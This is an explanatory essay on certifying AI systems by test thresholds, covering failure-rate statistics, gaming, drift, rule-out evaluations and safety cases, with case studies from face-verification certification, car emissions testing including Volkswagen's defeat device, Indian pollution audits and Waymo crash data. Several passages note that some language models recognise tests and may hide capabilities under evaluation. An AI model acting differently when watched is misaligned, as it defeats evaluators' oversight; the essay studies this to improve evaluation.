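# Certifying AI Systems by Benchmark Thresholds, and Generalising from Tested Designs to Untested Ones

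## What a safety certificate claims and what a passed test can show

A safety certificate is a statement by a developer, a tester or an authority that a system or class of systems meets a stated safety requirement. Makers of cars, aircraft software and medical devices have worked under such certificates, or something similar, for decades, and governments now ask for comparable evidence about AI systems. The certificate often rests on a single number. A tester runs the system through a fixed set of trials, counts the failures or points, and compares the total with the threshold for passing.

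Numerical thresholds are appealing because they can settle arguments. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, puts a figure on acceptable risk, and they want a public authority to set one. But a tester sees perhaps a few thousand trials, on one copy of one version, while the people who rely on the certificate care about millions of uses, next year's update, and sometimes products that nobody has tested. A claim that the certificate also holds for untested systems is a class claim, and no score can justify it without further assumptions.

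### The parts of a certificate

FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its passwordless login standards, certifies face-verification software that compares a customer's selfie with the photograph on a passport or driving licence. Under its certification policy (FIDO Alliance, 2024), each certificate lists the product's name and version, the test environment, the level reached, the date of the laboratory's evaluation and an expiry date three years after issue. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) gives the numbers for each level.

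The product must reject strangers who present someone else's document, accept the real owner, and reject fakes held up to the camera, such as deepfake video. Each requirement has its own threshold. At the higher of the two levels, the product must accept fewer than 1 in 3,000 strangers and reject fewer than 7 in 100 genuine users, or 5 in 100 if it reads the photograph electronically from the document. No single type of fake may succeed more than 7% of the time, and fakes of all types together must succeed less than 4% of the time. People chose these thresholds and sometimes revise them. A 2017 draft of FIDO's requirements put the limit for rejecting genuine users at 3%, and a 2020 revision changed it to 5%.

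The next part is the operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users and surroundings for which the certificate is meant to hold. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues call these the "operational design domain", a car industry term that they extend to AI systems generally. In the FIDO scheme, the conditions include the declared environment and the way the product reads the document. The last two parts are the systems covered (a named version of a named product) and the expiry date.

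Other schemes have a similar structure. Levy and Perl's has two elements, an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. Both are fixed publicly before testing, so a later re-test against them either confirms or refutes the certificate. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme of the Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA, which requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance set according to risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain. TÜV AUSTRIA limits its certificate to defined uses, audits the holder every year and, like FIDO, requires re-certification after three years.

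### Four steps away from the test

A passed test shows how a system performed in past trials. Each step in generalising beyond those trials needs its own assumption.

The shortest inference is from the tested items to all the operating conditions. It requires exchangeability, which means that the tested and untested cases are alike for the purpose at hand. If we wrote the outcome of every use on a card and shuffled the cards, nobody could sort them back into tested and untested better than by chance. The tested cases can then stand in for the rest. Drawing the test cases at random from real use guarantees exchangeability. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the stronger assumption that most of machine learning relies on, that all samples come independently from one unchanging process.

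Real tests only approximate this. FIDO's laboratories recruit people aged 18 and over in roughly equal age bands, let them practise first, and want them motivated to succeed. A hurried sixteen-year-old is not exchangeable with these people. For language models the gap can be wider. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security vendor APIsec, compared the prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur adds that real attackers' prompts might be much closer to the benchmarks, and that no large public collection exists to check. Whatever the size of this gap, all of a system's failures could come from inputs that the test barely covers but users enter daily. A clean run therefore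 puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test and real-world distributions are linked. In September 2026 Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that it is very hard to make evaluation results informative beyond the settings of the test.

The inference from the tested copy to the deployed copy is often harder than it looks. When a FIDO laboratory tests software-only products, the vendor builds a test environment separate from the commercial one, and FIDO recommends switching off the limit on repeated attempts. The inference assumes that the two environments behave alike in everything that matters. A deployed language model may have different instructions, filters and tools around it than the tested copy had, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

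Extending a certificate to a later version assumes that the change did not affect the tested property. FIDO requires a new certificate after any hardware change that affects biometric performance. After a significant software update, the vendor writes an impact analysis and FIDO's secretariat decides whether re-testing is required. For a "derivative" certificate, which covers a new product built on a certified one, the vendor asserts that the certified functions are unchanged and the secretariat reviews the assertion. This is a small class claim, and a fairly reasonable one when engineers can identify the component they didn't change. But retraining a neural network can change all of its weights at once, which may leave no unchanged component to identify.

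The longest step is from one design family to others. A design family is a group of systems that share architecture, training method, data or developer, so their results are not independent. A thousand trials on one product provide a thousand observations of that product, but only one observation of how such a product might be built. More trials on the same system therefore add no support for generalising to other families, and testing several systems from one family may add less than their number suggests.

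### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose now that the nearest step is sound and the trials are independent. What does a clean sheet establish? If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have been a 5% fluke, so set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces the formalised result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

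A system that completes a thousand trials without failing could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, a service used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

FIDO uses the same rule at 80% confidence instead of 95%, which lowers the constant from 3 to 1.61. For the higher level of face verification, a laboratory needs 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs. If no pair produces a false match, the upper limit on the false match rate is 1.61/4,950, or 0.0325%, just below the required maximum of 1 in 3,000 (0.033%). At 95% confidence, the same result would give an upper limit of about 0.06%, well above that maximum. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, although each person appears in 99 of them.

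Prompts in language-model tests often lack independence too, because benchmark writers produce many of them from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts then give about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur warns that substituting the reduced n is an approximation.

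Under the rule of three, showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of clean trials. Levy and Perl use aviation as their model, where a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Showing that by clean trials alone, at 95% confidence, would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flight. Engineers instead justify aviation's figure by analysing each function and following a documented development process. RoMA, the statistical tool that Levy and Perl propose for neural networks, avoids the rule of three in another way. It samples small random changes to an input, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer, fits a normal curve to those values and estimates the failure probability from the curve's tail. The extra precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve in a region where there may be no data,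 and Levy and Perl concede that the assumption fails in some domains.

### How pass rules err

Certifying a system requires a decision as well as an estimate. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and a system passes the test if it has at most one failure in 1,000 trials. A system whose true failure rate is 0.3%, three times the limit, has about a 5% chance of no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) and about a 15% chance of exactly one, so it passes about 20% of the time. This is a false pass, because the system passes although its true failure rate is worse than the threshold. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% meets the requirement but fails the test about 26% of the time.

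Changing the number of permitted failures only trades one error for the other. More trials reduce both.

| Trials | Failures allowed | System at 0.1% wrongly fails | System at 0.3% wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 26% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 5% | 0.2% |

An authority that wants 95% confidence that a system meets the 0.1% requirement needs 2,995 trials with no errors. A system with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass that test only one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate near 0.0035%, almost thirty times lower than the requirement. In its requirements, FIDO expects vendors to aim well inside each limit so that an unlucky test doesn't make them fail.

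The reliability of a pass also depends on the mix of candidates. Under the one-failure rule, if half the candidates have a failure rate of 0.1% and half have a rate of 0.3%, about 21% of the certified systems are false passes. If nine in ten candidates are at 0.3%, the share rises to about 71%, with the same test and threshold. Kaur also weighs the consequences of each kind of error. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who initially thinks harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, needs 9,204 trials without harm before approving.

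### Measuring the wrong thing, and being made to

All this arithmetic concerns how precisely a test measures something, whereas construct validity is the degree to which it measures the property it is named for. *Measuring what Matters (2025)*, a paper on language-model benchmarks, breaks construct validity into parts that can be checked. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the property. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar properties, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with scores on tests of different ones. Convergent and discriminant validity go back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should correlate if they all measure mathematical reasoning.

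A reader could mistake the FIDO certificate's claim "Accepts fewer than 1 in 3,000 impostors" for a claim about protection against fraud. The impostors in this part of the test make no effort to deceive and simply present their own face. FIDO notes that the figure gives no information about dedicated attacks, so it requires separate tests with fakes. For language models, Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes of wording or format flipped leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases. A refusal benchmark that uses only one wording per request may therefore be measuring the effect of that wording.

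Gaming is raising the test result without a matching gain in the property the test stands for. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that once people have a reason to hit a measure, the measure stops tracking what it used to track. Gaming doesn't require blatant cheating. The 0.3% system above has a one-in-five chance of passing, so a developer who can take three fresh tests and submit the best result will pass about half the time with the same system. Training on the test items is worse, because it breaks exchangeability directly. To guard against this, FIDO's programme for biometric sensors and similar components lets a laboratory re-test changed matching software on stored data from the earlier test only if the vendor has never received that data.

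### Drift

Even an honest, well-targeted test becomes weaker evidence over time, because the system can change after it is tested. An update or a new component can change it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the change may also be outside the system owner's control, as when an application runs on a language model that another company changes without notice.

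The conditions a system faces can also change while the system stays the same. FIDO added deepfake video to its tests only in August 2023, so a sensor certified before then might be unchanged today but face fakes that its testers never tried.

Tests also become outdated as their items leak into training data, scores bunch near the top, or testers learn better methods. FIDO gives each version of its requirements a "sunset date", after which laboratories can no longer certify against it, but it states that a product doesn't become untrustworthy on that day. An expiry date is a crude way to handle such changes. A three-year term may suit a face matcher, but it is a guess about how fast things change, and the test provides no evidence for it.

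### When the low score is the good news

In a rule-out evaluation, unlike the tests discussed so far, the reassuring result is a low score, which the tester takes as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule of this kind, which uses LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. If a model scores above 50%, the developer will start a full set of dangerous-capability tests; otherwise, it will continue without them.

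A software bug, a clumsy prompt or a tester short of time usually lowers a score. If the system must reach a threshold to be certified, this can keep the developer from getting a certificate. In a rule-out evaluation, a low score is the reassuring result, so the same problems can make a system look safer than it is. NPR reported that the nonprofit SecureBio got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model, although under a standard adopted by several evaluators, at least twenty are often necessary.

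Kaur's remedy is a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a model already known to have the capability. This matters because a test's error rates determine how much a negative result shows. Suppose a testing campaign elicits dangerous behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it also elicits the behaviour from 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing only reduces the odds to two thirds of what they were. Kaur believes hardly any laboratory reports such rates. A control can still mislead if the model under test detects the test and does not show the capability.

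### Safety cases

The main alternative to a bare threshold is a safety case, which is a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Lee and colleagues describe the usual form as claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The practice comes from fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power.

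A threshold result can serve as evidence in a safety case, usually for a narrow sub-claim. Suppose a bank wants to argue that its face-verification product is safe enough for opening accounts. One sub-claim would be that strangers rarely match by accident. The 4,950 pairs tested without a false match support this, provided that the bank also argues that its customers resemble the test crew. A second sub-claim, that fakes held up to the camera fail, would rest on separate test results. A third would concern attackers who bypass the camera and feed a video straight into the software. FIDO sets no failure rate for that attack. Instead, the vendor documents its protections and the laboratory checks the documentation. The bank must also argue that it runs the certified version and that somebody will notice when the software changes. A certificate alone doesn't include these assumptions, so a critic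 can challenge only the score.

Safety cases are also hard to apply to AI. Classical safety cases assumed that a system was built to a specification, that engineers understood its behaviour, and that it did not change between reviews. Lee and colleagues argue that modern AI systems break these assumptions, because developers discover many capabilities only after training and often have nothing to compare a system with except another system that nobody has certified. They propose keeping the safety case current by tying its claims to monitoring and revising it with each update.

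A safety case also lacks the clear pass or fail result that made thresholds attractive. Two competent people can read the same argument and disagree, and the person writing it usually works for the developer. Kaur suggests a discipline that might carry over, which is to work out the most that each piece of evidence could shift a reasonable person's belief and reject any case that claims more confidence than its evidence could jointly support. Nobody has yet formalised how to add those amounts up, and Kaur doubts whether the idea would work in a real case, which mixes numbers and judgement.

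## Emissions tests: approving a vehicle family and paying the tester

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, an authority has to approve it. The maker takes a few cars to a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed speed pattern on rollers while instruments analyse the exhaust. The resulting approval covers every car of the same type. The test has pass limits for several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs. Each car also gets an official value for carbon dioxide (CO2). There is no CO2 limit for a single car, but the maker's average over all its cars registered in a year has to meet a target.

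*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compares those official values with what cars emit on the road. The paper is from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that has tracked the difference since 2012. Its figures matter here because carmakers gamed the test even though the class claim in emissions testing, that a few tested cars can represent thousands of untested ones, is about as sound as such claims get.

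### The interpolation family

One car model can come in hundreds of versions, with different wheels, seats and roof rails, and testing each one would take years. The current laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), therefore groups cars into interpolation families. EU Regulation 2017/1151 (EUR-Lex, 2020) counts cars as one type only if they match on the family's criteria and fall within a single range of CO2 values.

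Cars in the same family must share the features that determine how efficiently they turn fuel into motion. They have the same engine, the same type and model of gearbox with nearly the same gear ratios, and the same number of driven axles. They also share the control strategy for every part of the powertrain that affects CO2 emissions. Their weight, tyres and body shape may differ.

Those permitted differences act through road load, which is the force resisting the car's forward motion. *International*, a reference page on the WLTP, defines the family as vehicles whose CO2 emissions depend linearly on road load alone. The laboratory therefore tests a car from each end of the family. Vehicle H needs the most energy to complete the test cycle and vehicle L needs the least. For any other member, the maker calculates the energy demand E from the car's weight, rolling resistance and aerodynamic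 drag, and reads the CO2 value off a straight line:

CO2 = CO2(L) + [CO2(H) − CO2(L)] × [E − E(L)] / [E(H) − E(L)]

Suppose L needs 10 megajoules and emits 120 g/km, while H needs 12 megajoules and emits 140 g/km. A version with wide tyres that needs 11.5 megajoules is three quarters of the way from L to H, so its official value is 135 g/km, although nobody has tested it.

This works because burning a litre of petrol always releases about 2.3 kg of CO2, and over a narrow range an engine's fuel use rises almost linearly with how hard it has to work. The formula also extrapolates very little, because the rules let the line extend no more than 3 g/km past either tested car. Testing another car can also show that the line is wrong. Under a draft EU amendment circulated through the WTO, an approval extends to further vehicles of the type only if the tested car's CO2 lies on or below the line.

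But the line predicts only what the laboratory would have measured. If the results for H and L are both 10 g/km too low, the predictions for every car between them will be too low by the same amount.

### Volkswagen's second calibration

Software can easily recognise a laboratory test because the speed pattern is public, the car stands on rollers, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the inputs to Volkswagen's software included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran its full emissions controls. In normal driving it reduced them, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that this produced NOx emissions of up to 40 times the standard. American law bans such software as a "defeat device".

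In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, measured Volkswagen diesels' emissions on the road and found excess NOx that laboratory tests had not detected. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the excess appeared both in older cars, which trapped NOx on a catalyst, and in newer ones, which neutralised it with urea, so a fault in one kind of catalyst could not explain both. After the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that three generations of its cars had a second calibration, meant to run only during certification tests.

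EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. CARB's release, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covers four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, and Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reports that about 482,000 cars were involved.

A bigger sample would not have helped, because the cars would have kept passing the same test. Engineers define a vehicle family by hardware because hardware determines CO2, but Volkswagen's cars shared their fault through the company's software, across hardware generations that an engineer would have put in separate families. EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency told manufacturers it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices.

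### The legal version

For CO2, carmakers could get unrealistically low results without breaking the law. ICCT (2015) identified four main reasons why official values had become unrealistic, beginning with how makers determined road load, the resistance a car meets on the road. Before the laboratory test, the maker lets a car coast to a stop on a track and measures how quickly it slows. The laboratory then sets the rollers to imitate that resistance. A smooth track and carefully chosen tyres make the car coast unusually well, so the rollers are set to a lower resistance and the car emits less CO2 in the test.

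Europe's old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), gave makers other ways to improve their results. A maker could start with a fully charged battery, so that the engine did less charging during the test, and could declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the one measured. Each gain is small, but they compound, and a maker who declines to use them looks worse than its competitors in the official figures.

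The ICCT measures the outcome as a gap, the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official value. The table combines several of its series. The pooled figures for the old test come from the ICCT's 2015 paper, from *Road Tested* for 2015 and from *From laboratory to road* for 2017. Most of the figures for German drivers, who log their fuel on the website Spritmonitor, come from Dornoff and colleagues. The values for 2001 and 2023, and all the on-board readings, come from the successor report, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). From 2011 on, the columns for German drivers and on-board meters exclude plug-in hybrids.

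| Year | Old test, pooled data | Old test, German drivers | WLTP, German drivers | WLTP, on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | 4% | | |
| 2011 | | 24% | | |
| 2014 | 40% | | | |
| 2015 | 42% | | | |
| 2016 | | 37% | | |
| 2017 | 39% | | | |
| 2018 | | 33% | 8% | |
| 2019 | | 30% | | |
| 2021 | | | 12% | 18% |
| 2022 | | | 14% | 18% |
| 2023 | | | 12% | 19% |

Small movements in this table mean little, because successive reports changed their data and methods. For example, the ICCT itself describes the 2017 figure as a stabilisation, and the apparent dip among German drivers after 2022 comes from a change of method. Using a consistent method, Díaz and colleagues find that the gap rose by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023.

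The long rise under the old test is much too large to dismiss in this way. A regulator could have corrected for a constant gap by multiplying every official value by the same factor, but the gap grew as the targets tightened. Between 2001 and 2017 the average official value fell from 170 to 119 g/km, yet the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* estimates that the growing gap cancelled about two thirds of the improvement. Some of that growth may be innocent, since a fuel-saving technology can happen to work better on the test cycle than in traffic. Either way, a reduction in the official value no longer meant an equal reduction on the road.

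The gap also differs between makers. Díaz and colleagues put the average for 2021 to 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids, at 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. A Toyota and a Renault with the same official figure of 120 g/km might therefore emit about 131 and 151 g/km.

### Repairs

Europe changed the laboratory test first. Between 2017 and 2020 it replaced the old procedure with the WLTP, which sets stricter and more detailed conditions. The change reduced the gap for German drivers' 2018 cars from about a third to 8%. The gap soon began to widen again, but most of the improvement has lasted.

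Regulators also began testing cars on public roads. In the real-driving test that the EU introduced from 2016, described in an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, a car carries portable analysers through traffic and weather that make the speed pattern hard to anticipate. The test targets pollutants such as NOx. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) called for extending it to CO2 and for independent checks on cars already in use. Since September 2020, EU law has required national authorities to carry out such checks, with at least one test for every 40,000 new cars registered.

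The most thorough fix is to put a fuel meter in every car. New combustion and hybrid cars have needed one since 2021. The meter records lifetime fuel use and mileage. Garages read the data during servicing if the owner consents, and some makers collect it wirelessly. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter data from about 8 million cars and found a gap 5 to 7 points wider than the one from German drivers' logs. A likely reason is that people who log their fuel mostly own their cars privately, while company cars tend to have a larger gap and make up around 60% of new registrations.

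The 8 million cars are not a random sample. The readings cover 42% of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, and wireless data come disproportionately from expensive models. Weighting by registrations lowers the 2023 gap by more than 3 percentage points, to the 19% in the table.

EU law already requires the European Commission to check that WLTP values stay representative and to consider adjusting makers' results from 2030. Dornoff and colleagues propose a method for using such data to make the adjustment. Suppose a maker's petrol cars had a gap of 12% in 2021 and 2022, 16% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, and the maker reports an official average of 80 g/km in 2027. The last two gaps average 18%, so real emissions are about 80 × 1.18 = 94.4 g/km. The regulator adds 3.8 g/km to recover the excess from 2023 and divides the total by 1.12, which gives 87.7 g/km. It would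 compare this figure with the target, so the maker would gain nothing from letting the gap grow. The method does not correct for the original 12% gap.

### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed driver

Plug-in hybrids, which run on a charged battery or an engine, have a far larger gap. Díaz and colleagues put it at 265% for cars registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023, so the average 2023 car emitted about five times its official value.

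The cause is mostly an assumption about how much people drive on the battery. The laboratory measures the car once with a charged battery and once with an empty one, then combines the results using a utility factor, which is the share of driving that regulators assume will be in battery-powered mode. If a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km when the battery is flat, a utility factor of 80% gives it an official value of 30 g/km. If its owner does only 20% of the driving on the battery, it emits an average of 120 g/km, even if both laboratory measurements are accurate.

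The utility factor also rises with electric range, so a larger battery improves the official value whether or not anyone plugs the car in. The newest figures look consistent with that. The European Environment Agency (2026) published data for 2024 on 3 September, and the campaign group Transport & Environment has analysed the readings from 220,000 plug-in hybrids. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that on-road emissions rose from 138 g/km for cars registered in 2023 to 145 g/km in the new data, while the official value fell from 28 to 24. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that the average plug-in hybrid emits only 14% less than a conventional car. Coverage is always thinnest for the newest cars, so the exact ratio may shift, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a factor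 of six.

The EU adjusted the utility factor in 2025 and plans a further change in 2027. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) expected the gap to fall from around 300% to about 200% in 2027. That fall may not happen. Carmakers want the 2027 change cancelled, and electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

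### Who pays the tester

In its 2016 report, the ICCT also asked regulators to break the financial ties between carmakers and the organisations that test their cars. We can't tell from the gap alone how much those ties matter, since a scrupulous laboratory would also have used the tolerances the law allowed. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

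Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years running, and risked losing their licence for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors had presumably stopped taking them.

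The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more. The other plants kept the old system, but the researchers back-checked a sample of them near the end for comparison.

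Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney. The back-checks found 59% of plants above it. If the back-checks were right, more than half of the auditors' passes must have been false, even if every compliant plant passed. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little, but random variation would not push the auditors' readings so consistently in the plants' favour.

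Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up readings that showed narrow compliance, perhaps because a very clean result would have attracted attention or cost money to document. If plants had instead been cleaning their exhaust only as much as the law required, the back-checks would also have clustered just below the limit.

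False reports of compliance across all pollutants fell by about 80% under random assignment, central pay and back-checks. The share of particulate readings in the suspicious band fell from 73% to 39%, still well above the 14% in the matching back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying them. This makes it hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest or incompetent auditors.

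About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The plants that cleaned up were those far above the limit, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, so the reform would have looked like a failure if judged only by pass rates.

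The experiment does not isolate the effect of who pays, since the changes came as a package and each may need the others. A centrally paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked their work, and any auditor has a reason to be lenient if the plant can dismiss them. The only evidence on a single change is a rise in reported pollution of about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began in the second year, and that comparison was not randomised.

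### From exhausts to software

The lesson about payment probably carries over to AI, because it depends on what testers earn and risk, not on what they measure, though Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. Two competent laboratories measuring the same chimney should get about the same number, so a back-check can expose a false one. But teams looking for dangerous behaviour in a language model may disagree honestly, even if both are competent, because one thought of a better prompt. This difference matters for anyone drafting laws on AI verifiers, because teams whose pay depended on agreement might learn to look in the same places.

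Regulators could also check AI systems in ordinary use, as they do cars. This may be cheaper for a hosted model, because a regulator could send test questions through normal customer accounts instead of fitting analysers to a vehicle. But a developer could cheat as Volkswagen did, by making the product behave differently when tested. Developers can change a hosted model overnight or treat one account differently from another. Some language models also recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to.

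The family rule is the hardest part to transfer to AI systems. Fitting wider tyres doesn't change the engine, and an engineer can explain beforehand why the CO2 value will move along a line and roughly how far. Retraining a neural network may change every part of it, and nobody knows of a quantity that helps predict the network's behaviour as road load helps predict a car's CO2 value. Testing a cautious version and a permissive one therefore doesn't establish that a third version, trained on a mixture of their data, will fall between them. It might refuse more requests than either, or comply with something that both refused. To include the third version in the certificate, a tester needs results from that version or a separate reason to think that its behaviour stayed the same.

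## Driverless cars: failure rates, test miles and software updates

Every time the developer of a driverless car updates the software, it has to generalise from a tested design to an untested one. Showing that even one fixed version is safe enough is hard. Fatal crashes are rare per mile whoever is driving, so a test has to cover a very large number of miles before the absence of a death is much evidence of safety.

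### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how long. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three, with miles in place of trials, gives the death-free distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no more dangerous than that:

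n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years, or 1,250 car-years, to cover roughly 275 million miles. American drivers together cover that distance in under an hour.

That much driving would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody dies. By the same reasoning, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

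Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose they are 20% safer. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. The cars' total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, so the gap of 25 is roughly two and a half standard deviations. That is just enough for a test with a 5% chance of wrongly finding an equally dangerous car safer and an 80% chance of detecting the real improvement. The hundred cars would need 518 years to drive that far. If they were only 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles, because the distance required grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. The human death rate would also change during the test. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

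More common outcomes are much easier to test. Police reports record 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate. The hundred cars could drive that far in two months.

Butler and Finelli made the same argument about safety-critical software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, summarises their conclusion that some systems need a failure rate so low that nobody could run enough failure-free tests to establish it. Engineers call this "ultra-high reliability". Some have proposed that driverless cars should be a hundred times safer than human drivers. To show this by driving, a company would need 27.5 billion death-free miles, or about 1,250 years with the same hundred cars, so belief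 in such a claim must rest on something other than test driving.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. That project is now Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had earlier reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 275 million miles take about 16 months. But Waymo drove these miles with the service already open to passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove before release.

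Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same cities. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The table gives the main results, with counts calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, so they are slightly too narrow.

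| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

This is Waymo's analysis of its own product, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data. The most debatable step is raising the injury figure for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in the first row would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures in the other two rows, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

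The evidence is strong for both ordinary and serious injuries, though for serious injuries it rests on three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found a reduction of 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Waymo's later figures were 92% and then 95%. This rise is poor evidence that the cars are improving, because the estimate is based on so few crashes.

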